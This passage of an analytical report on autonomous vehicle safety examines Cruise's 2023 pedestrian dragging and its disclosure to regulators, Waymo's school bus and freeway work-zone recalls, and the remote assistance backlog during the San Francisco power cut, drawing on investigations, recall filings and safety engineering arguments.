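| 4.7 before | She stops in front of the Nissan | 15 mph |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 before | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
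| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 after | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 after | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 after | It starts forward again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 after | Uneven wheel rotation triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 after | The robotaxi comes to rest | 0 |

### Why the robotaxi moved again

Exponent found no sensor, computer, actuator or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The explanation is what the software inferred from its data.

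The robotaxi had tracked the woman correctly for more than 35 seconds. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the tracking became intermittent, and the software last identified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. After that it registered only that something occupied the road ahead. Losing her position affected what the car did after the collision, but losing the label "pedestrian" did not, because Cruise's software treated everything it hit as a possible pedestrian unless it was a vehicle or something similarly large.

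The software determined which side of the car had been hit from the positions of tracked objects just before the impact. By then the woman was so low and close that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

That error changed the car's response. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the car would pull over after many collisions and stay where it was after others, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. If the software had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Because it recorded a side impact instead, it chose an "outermost lane stop", which meant moving to the lane nearest the kerb.

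The robotaxi was already in that lane. But Cruise's map had the wrong label for the lane's outer edge, so the software didn't accept the position as a place to stop. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either one would probably have kept the car still, so a fault tree would join the two errors with an AND gate.

The dragging ended because the left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. It did not recognise that a person was underneath, even though a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Without the wheel problem, the robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

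These events involved the combined work of people who designed the sensing, drew the map and wrote the rules for responding to a crash. Cruise redacted the tables that matched collisions to responses, along with its reasons for the pull-over rules. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) points out that outsiders can't tell whether Cruise had identified the risk of this combination and accepted it, or had never identified it.

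### When a minimal risk condition adds risk

The robotaxi was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable state that an automated vehicle is designed to enter when it cannot continue safely. Pulling over is usually sensible, because other drivers can hit a car stopped in a traffic lane, and the car can block an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency crews had already complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and obstructing emergency scenes. After a scrape with another car, moving a few metres to the kerb removes most of these dangers and has little downside.

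Cruise used a similar idea for malfunctions. The car pulled over if it could still drive reasonably well, and stopped in its lane if it had lost its main driving functions. This scale measured how well the car could move but not whether moving would hurt somebody, which was what mattered when a woman was under the car.

Koopman argues that the term "minimal risk condition" is misleading. The industry standard that defines it requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, which may not be the state with the lowest risk. Suppose that dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as leaving a car in a traffic lane for a minute, including the risk of a second collision. Pulling over is then the better choice only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. The chance is almost certainly that low after a flat tyre, but almost certainly not after the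 car has hit something that its own software treats as a possible pedestrian. An estimate that the impact was on the side is too weak as evidence to bring the chance below 1 in 10,000.

Cruise's remote staff had a video and audio link to the car within about five seconds of the impact, so waiting for them would also have caused little delay. But the car had set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman proposes that after a crash a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be under the car. This would be a safety constraint, a condition the car must meet whatever its average record. More cars would then stand in traffic after minor collisions until remote staff answered. Koopman suspects that public anger about blocked lanes had pushed Cruise towards moving immediately, but Cruise's own reasons are among the parts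 it blacked out.

### Could the robotaxi have avoided hitting her?

Koopman identifies several missed chances before the impact. The earliest came while the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane. The car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph in those 2.6 seconds because its software predicted she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks this was inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed. The law also allows "any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian, so a violation isn't certain. But a slower car would have had more time to respond to what followed.

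The robotaxi could also have reacted to the danger in the next lane. About 4.8 seconds before it hit the woman, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, but did not account for what would happen if they hit each other.

The car's last chance to avoid her came when she landed in front of it, 0.78 seconds before contact. Exponent calculated that a brake command at that moment would have just avoided her. The software issued the command about half a second later, which slowed the car by only 0.5 mph before contact. A command between those two times might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

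Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. People typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. To avoid her, a driver in the robotaxi's place would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan collision. Only the quickest drivers who noticed that collision at once could have done so. A driver who reacted only after she landed could not have braked in time.

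A computer that responded to the Nissan's impact within a second would have had more than a second to spare. Yet Exponent also wrote that the robotaxi might not have avoided the pedestrian even if it had reacted to that impact. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own 0.78-second figure, and redactions in the pages on the robotaxi's collision with her make it difficult to check. Exponent's claim was cautious, but when Cruise released the findings, it wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

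According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". It was unusual, and predicting where a person will land after a car hits them would be hard. Koopman replies that designers can foresee that a crash may throw a pedestrian into another lane, and that a car can slow down near an imminent collision without predicting its outcome. The point about slowing down is the stronger argument, because the software only has to recognise the danger.

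Whoever was at fault for the first collision, the robotaxi did worse after it than a competent human would have. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's defenders can fairly point to the Nissan driver, whom the police judged most at fault and who had not been caught when Koopman wrote, but that driver had no part in the dragging. The police also cited the pedestrian for traffic violations. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects to the common shorthand "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", which he considers as incomplete as Cruise's first public statement.

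### Who knew about the dragging

Contractors in Arizona staffed Cruise's remote assistance centre, where they advised the cars on request but did not steer them. In Cruise's notes from interviews the following week, one operator recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not confirm these accounts because one operator declined an interview and the other didn't reply. Even if the accounts are accurate, the operators connected too late to stop the car from setting off.

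Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, though a bystander did. Cruise first classed the event as a minor collision and took two hours to raise it to the highest level. Contractors at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled. The photographs were in Cruise's database by 2:23 a.m., but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee understood that night that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

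The crisis team had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the robotaxi dragged her. The fire department had reported a woman pinned under a driverless car without mentioning the Nissan, and early news stories blamed Cruise, so the team concentrated on correcting those stories. A full 45-second video became available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until the rest of the car's data had uploaded, more than four hours later.

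At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director, Matt Wood, worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and he told the crisis team's online channel. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where his finding was discussed. Later that day engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the crash an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer decided against grounding the fleet, citing its overall record.

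Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At 95% confidence, one event in that distance is compatible with a true rate as high as about one per million miles. Even a low rate would not be enough to show that the risk was acceptable, because the harm was so severe. The cars remained in service for about three more weeks with the same post-collision software.

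### What regulators heard

On 3 October Cruise briefed the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Notes from a preparatory meeting described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue", but staff still planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Wood's internet connection kept failing, so NHTSA's officials did not see the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. City officials, who had no power to regulate robotaxis, saw the video without interruptions that afternoon and asked about the second movement.

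How much of the video the DMV saw remains in dispute. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) maintains that the footage it was shown ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full video, or tried to, but a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. The law firm found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, but it did not interview any of the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM.

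Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of the meeting, but left the dragging out of the crash reports it filed after one day and ten days. The company included the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM pressed for a fuller account. Cruise staff were still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact hours after senior leaders had learned otherwise. Smith considers this the most clearly indefensible part of the affair, and concludes that at some point the deception of the public became intentional.

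On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public in driverless cars and to test them without a safety driver. It suspended the first permit on the grounds that the cars weren't safe for public operation, because one had moved with a pedestrian underneath, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the movement. Koopman suspects that the non-disclosure mattered more to the DMV's decision.

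Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles and issued an update that would have kept the car stationary after the October collision. The update changed the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses a response, so it did not address the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian or its failure to anticipate the Nissan's crash. The chief executive and other senior managers left, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million.

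NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 16 October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), investigators reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries. The car had tried to avoid the collision in all five. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and noting that Cruise had ceased operations and no longer had any driving software in use on public roads.

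## Waymo's school bus and freeway recalls: safety rules that conflicted

Cruise's robotaxi set off again because its software had misjudged a collision. Waymo, the self-driving subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, found a different problem in its robotaxis. They stopped for school buses, as the law requires, but then drove past them because the software also had a rule against holding up buses. Some months later, Waymo cars drove into freeway roadworks. Waymo said this was partly because the software had prioritized avoiding other dangers. The company issued new software for both problems, but more incidents followed each update.

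### Why cars that had stopped for a bus drove on

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a hinged arm while children get on or off. Texas law, for example, requires other drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

Waymo's cars could do this. They also had features to keep them from impeding "priority vehicles", including city buses and school buses, which is sensible because a robotaxi that blocks a bus delays everybody on board. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that these features had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached the fleet broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, some encounters went like this:

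1. The car detects a school bus with its signals on, and slows or stops.
2. While the car waits, the software predicts what the vehicles around it are about to do.
3. From these predictions, the software determines that the car may be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The software ranks clearing the way above staying still.
5. The car drives on while the bus's signals are still on.

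Waymo gave no example of a prediction that caused this. The software may have expected the bus to pull out across the car's lane, in which case a stationary car would be an obstacle.

The table shows when the two rules conflict.

| What the software determines | Bus signals off | Bus signals on |
|---|---|---|
| The car is not in anyone's way | Drive on | Stay stopped |
| The car is in a priority vehicle's way | Clear the way | The rules conflict, and the car should stay stopped |

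A test of the school bus rule would put the car in front of a bus with its signals on. With the old prediction software, the car would wait and pass the test. A test of the rule about priority vehicles would use a bus with its signals off that was trying to pull out, and the car would move aside and pass that test too. Engineers could also test the new prediction software separately by comparing its forecasts with what road users then did. It might well be more accurate than the old version on average and still be wrong about a few stopped buses. None of these tests includes a bus with its signals on and a car that the software classifies as being in the bus's way.

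The wrong ranking may have been in the software long before August. It would have done no harm until the software judged that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way. The new release led the software to make that judgment, so an engineer who reviewed only the changed code could have overlooked the unchanged ranking. Reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX similarly overlooked its unchanged sensors. An analyst using STPA would have had a reason to ask when "clear the way" becomes unsafe.

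Waymo did not describe its pre-release tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it tried the combination. It found the problem fairly quickly through monitoring on the road. The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to install a fix outside its normal schedule, and finished on 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. By the time it filed the recall on 10 December, it had updated all 3,067 cars.

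The cars kept driving near schools in the meantime. Austin's school district recorded 19 illegal passes in the 2025–26 school year, according to The Robot Report, including one just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told it about the software updates. Waymo was still installing the fix for part of that month, so some of the five cars may have had the old version. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo refused.

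### The remote assistant who answered "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

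This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), published on 3 March as preliminary and subject to change. Five human drivers passed the same bus, four before the Waymo moved and one behind it. There was no crash. The NTSB was still investigating in November and had not announced a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

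The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered wrongly. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the bus's red lights were flashing. The question may have been part of the problem, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" doesn't show which of these the assistant was rejecting.

Remote assistance is a safeguard, so its errors belong in the risk calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software is unsure about one stopped school bus in 50 and asks for help, and that assistants wrongly answer "No" to one in 100 of these requests. The car will then illegally pass one bus in 5,000 (1/50 × 1/100). A fleet that meets 1,000 stopped school buses each school day will make one illegal pass every five school days on average. The assistants' error rate is particularly easy to underestimate. A rate measured on ordinary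 scenes would be too low, because the software asks for help mainly when a scene is hard to read. If assistants are wrong about one hard scene in 20, the fleet will average one illegal pass every school day.

A second assistant might not help much, because glare or an awkward angle could mislead everyone who sees the same camera picture. Treating the two answers differently would be more useful, because a wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept it waiting until the bus moved off. Waymo could therefore keep the car stopped after a "No" until its own sensors also showed that the signals were off. This would leave more robotaxis standing in traffic and create more work for the assistants, whose capacity had already become a problem during a power cut in San Francisco the month before.

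A simplified fault tree shows why the recall could not have prevented this incident.

```
Robotaxi passes a school bus whose signals are on
└── OR
    ├── Software does not detect the bus or its signals
    ├── Car stops, and software ranks clearing the way above waiting
    └── AND
        ├── Car stops, and software is unsure about the signals
        └── Remote assistant wrongly answers "No"
```

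Waymo mainly changed the ranking. It also made unspecified improvements around school buses, but the car in Austin could still pass a bus if a person gave it the wrong answer.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after Waymo finished installing the fix, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

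The fix therefore did not end the illegal passes, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while NHTSA's count may cover a much longer period after that. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 40 in the next ten, two-thirds would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number had fallen from ten to four. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the real totals are confidential and notes that a query is not a finding.

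Waymo replied that its cars had received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if someone catches the violation. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, while Koopman notes that reports in Atlanta depend on a witness.

### Freeway roadworks

Waymo's robotaxis first drove on freeways in November 2025, according to *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time* (James, 2025). The following spring, they entered work zones 13 times, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn figures in the table come from the documents for a later recall, which Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

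| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Passed ramp closure signs and entered planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | The same, also in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | 3 | Closed-lane incidents |

In Phoenix the cars failed to recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, Waymo said, the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks, may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Waymo did not name those hazards, but suppose cones close a lane ahead of the car, a lorry fills the next lane and another car is close behind. Braking hard could cause a rear-end collision, and moving into the lorry's lane could cause a side-on one. The gap between the cones looks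 empty because the workers are half a mile further on. If the software assigns a high penalty to the two collisions it can predict and a low penalty to entering an empty closed lane, it will choose the closed lane.

Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one misreads a closure, others that meet it under similar conditions are likely to do the same, whereas the driver following a human who misreads it will probably read it correctly. The closure is then a shared cause of failure, and road workers may face several cars in one night.

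Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents until it had made operational changes, and restricted it again on 19 May. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of work zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a closed lane. The assistants could do little to keep a car out, because at 65 mph it covers about 290 metres in ten seconds and may be well inside the work zone before anyone responds.

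Giving work zones more weight can also create new problems. A car that won't drive between the cones may have to stop in fast traffic if the next lane is full. After changing the ranking, engineers would have to retest those situations, including ones the car used to handle well.

By October the cars were entering closed lanes again, so the update had not solved the problem. There were 11 incidents in the 40 days to 9 November, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. These counts don't prove that the update had no effect, because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the later count may use a broader definition.

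On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding traffic back, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. After these incidents, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, though it kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

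Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final fix for that problem and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

The other recall concerned police directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. An officer's order to stop still applies when a lorry passes in between, so the software has to retain the order when the car's view of the officer is blocked. Waymo finished installing an update for this on 6 November.

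### A good average or a set of constraints

Waymo's overall record is nevertheless very good. In September 2026 the company published an analysis of 271 million driverless miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes its main result, that Waymo's cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. These figures imply about 1,026 crashes for the human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles, a gap far too large to be chance.

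The human figure is still an estimate, and Waymo did the analysis itself. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, calls the results promising but warns that they depend on the method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, did an independent study. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that robotaxi crash data are harder to sort through than data on human drivers. But both studies favour Waymo by such a wide margin that it would take a large error to reverse the result.

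On this evidence, one can argue that the fleet should be judged by its average safety. A reader of Koopman's article suggested that it is worth accepting robotaxis that are less safe in a few rare situations if they are much safer overall and far fewer people are hurt as a result. The argument assumes that total harm is what matters, that the past record predicts the future one, and that people who can't take a Waymo will travel in cars with human drivers.

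If those assumptions hold, Waymo's figures imply about three extra injury crashes for every million miles that move from its cars to human drivers. If keeping Waymo off Austin's roads during school bus hours moved 10,000 miles a day to human drivers, that would add up to 1.8 million miles and between five and six more injury crashes over 180 school days. A school district that asks for such a restriction should take that number seriously.

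The weakest of the three assumptions is that the record predicts future performance, because the software keeps changing. Koopman argued that if the school bus failures were new in the autumn of 2025, then Waymo's earlier miles had been driven by different software and had not predicted how the newer software would behave around buses. Waymo's recall report supports his argument, since it traces the original defect to one release. A record spanning many releases shows that Waymo has usually managed its changes well, but it can't show that the latest release is safe in every situation.

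The average is also insensitive to rare hazards. If a Waymo car had injured one child while passing a school bus, the company's total would have risen from about 185 injury crashes to 186, and the reduction would still round to 82%. The lack of collisions doesn't prove much either. Schools in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 illegal passes, and 25 passes without a collision are statistically compatible with a collision risk as high as 12% per pass. The true risk is probably far lower because, as Waymo noted, the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. But the evidence for this lower risk comes from the cars' design, and the crash record adds little to it.

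In *Embodied AI Safety*, Koopman argues that safety engineers should require a system to satisfy several constraints at once instead of optimising risk. A robotaxi might have to stay stopped for school buses and keep out of closed lanes, and a good record elsewhere would not excuse breaking either rule. The law already treats people this way, and Koopman thinks a human driver who had illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. He proposes that regulators consider a points system for robotaxis, which would force a company to stop operating in a given situation after repeated violations.

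This view assumes that some duties hold regardless of the fleet's average safety, and that a company can usually meet them without giving up the benefits of its fleet. The second assumption seems reasonable for school buses. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking apps to avoid school buses. Either would have protected the children while keeping most of the miles that contribute to the fleet's good average. These failures also raise a question of fairness, because they put children boarding a bus and crews mending a road at risk, while most of the benefit goes to others.

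The best reply is that no driver satisfies such constraints perfectly. Human drivers also break the rule against passing a stopped school bus, as five did in Austin that morning, and banning only the robotaxis could leave more people hurt. The comparison with one bad driver is also unfair to Waymo, whose violations were spread over about 3,000 cars. A workable constraint therefore has to allow some rate of failure, such as that of a careful human driver.

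After the fix, Waymo said its cars were better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly calculated that their record had been "perhaps 10x worse". Waymo was describing the updated software and Koopman the whole record, so the claims don't strictly contradict each other, but neither is reliable enough to base policy on.

Constraints can also conflict, as they did in these recalls. "Don't block a bus" and "stay stopped for a school bus" are both sensible, but a car that had to satisfy both would need a rule for which takes priority. A list of constraints is useful only if somebody also ranks them and tests the situations where more than one applies.

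Still, the comparison with a licensed driver has some merit. Waymo can change or withdraw its software across the whole fleet, whereas three thousand human drivers can't all correct the same mistake on the same day. Once Waymo knows of a repeated and dangerous violation, it has less excuse than those drivers for letting it continue. A narrow constraint is a better way to handle that kind of hazard than an average.

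Freeways are the clearest case, because Waymo's average is little evidence of how safely its cars drive on them. Its freeway service began only in November 2025, and the company interrupted it in the spring, so most of the 271 million miles must have been on other roads. The DMV's order restricted only freeway driving, unlike its suspension of Cruise's permits in 2023. Before Waymo's driverless cars can return to California's freeways, the company has to show that they can reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. They can keep carrying passengers on city streets in the meantime.

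## Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's trouble in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 arose only because hundreds of its cars were on the road together, unlike errors a single robotaxi can make, such as passing a school bus or driving into a closed lane. A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to handle dark signals, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But at some junctions cars stopped and waited for a remote assistant to confirm that they could go. In the early evening so many cars did this at once that the assistants fell behind, and the waiting cars blocked traffic, buses and emergency crews.

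### How the day went

Drivers are supposed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and takes turns to cross, and Waymo's cars do the same. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement published three days after the power cut, Waymo said it had added the confirmation check during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". At the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer said the check had worked in earlier, smaller outages.

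The times below come mainly from two filings to the commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. One is by Waymo (2026). The other, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also represents the city's fire, police and emergency management departments. The mayor's text message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

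| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers begin calling its emergency hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
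| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos were in the blacked-out area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, but people had to retrieve it after at least 63. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the confirmation check caused fewer than 1,593.

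Waymo told the commission that its cars had no "notable issues" with dark signals in the first few hours. The Voice of San Francisco reported that, at a hearing in March 2026, the city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, recalled trouble "almost immediately". Both could be right, because a few stopped cars would barely affect the fleet's statistics but would matter a lot to the firefighters who had to move one.

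It is less clear why requests rose so sharply at five o'clock, when the signals had been dark for hours. At the hearing, Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, attributed the rise to the scale of the outage as it continued into the evening, combined with the software's cautious approach to dark signals. The sun also set at about that time, which may have made the junctions harder for the software to interpret, but Waymo does not discuss this in either of its written accounts.

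### Why a cautious check blocked the streets

For one car, the check makes sense because the wait is only a few seconds and a second opinion might prevent a collision. But all the cars share the same assistants. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) put the number on duty worldwide at about 70 at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars.

That can be plenty on an ordinary day, when cars need help at unrelated moments. If a fleet averages 100 requests an hour, the actual number will usually be between about 80 and 120. If it averages 10,000, the number will usually be between about 9,800 and 10,200. The larger fleet needs only about 2% spare staff, while the smaller one needs 20%. A growing company can save money this way, but the margin is too small if one event makes many cars need help at once. The calculation then fails because the requests are no longer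 independent, as happened when rain made both of the delivery robot's detectors fail together.

An invented example shows how quickly a queue can form. Suppose a fleet makes 160 dark-signal crossings a minute, and its staff can answer 10 requests a minute. (Waymo's cars made far fewer crossings than this, and its filing doesn't give the number of requests or the rate at which assistants answered them.)

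| Crossings that produce a request | Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | Few | Short |
| 7% | 11.2 | 36 | Nearly 4 minutes |
| 10% | 16 | 180 | 18 minutes |
| 15% | 24 | 420 | 42 minutes |

Staff can keep up at anything up to 6.25%, where requests arrive as fast as they can answer them. At 10%, six more requests arrive each minute than they can answer, so after half an hour 180 cars are in the queue and the next one will wait 18 minutes. A manager who had seen staff keep up at 5% would have little reason to expect this.

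Even if the share of crossings that produce a request fell back from 10% to 5%, the staff would shorten the queue by only two cars a minute and need 90 minutes to clear it. A delay like this may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. The cars also still had to get off the streets, and some would have had to cross more dark junctions to do so.

The table assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. But a car waiting at one junction can't send a request from the next, which slows the growth of the queue. Some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, as Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos had crowded the junction outside his flat. Staff may therefore have to free particular cars first. If the car in the middle of a junction was the last to request help, assistants who answer requests in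 order will first deal with several cars that have nowhere to go. Smith suspects that managing the queue poorly could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He thinks companies will struggle to untangle such jams if they treat each car as independent.

A test with one car at one dark junction would not have revealed any of this. The car would have stopped, received an answer and crossed, and the earlier outages that Waymo's cars got through would have seemed to confirm the result. An analyst considering one car at a time would also have rated the harm from a short stop in the road as slight. When hundreds of cars may stop, the chance that one of them is in front of an ambulance is much higher.

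### The effect on emergency services

San Francisco identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked city buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes. In addition to the incidents involving the ambulance and the substation, the fire department recorded that a Waymo had blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building in Chinatown. At 5:32 p.m., dispatchers had messaged robotaxi companies to avoid that area. Twenty-one minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo, trying to get the car moved.

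The hotline was meant for clearing stopped cars when remote assistance had not. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile the emergency number was receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in remote assistance requests that had stranded the cars. The hotline had failed before, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

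These figures are rough. SFMTA acknowledges that the city didn't design its records to measure the effect of robotaxis, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut. Staff also had more urgent things to do than write reports, so the agency believes it missed many incidents. SFMTA doesn't say in its filing whether the 40-minute delay harmed whoever was waiting for the ambulance.

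### A software fault or a failure of operations?

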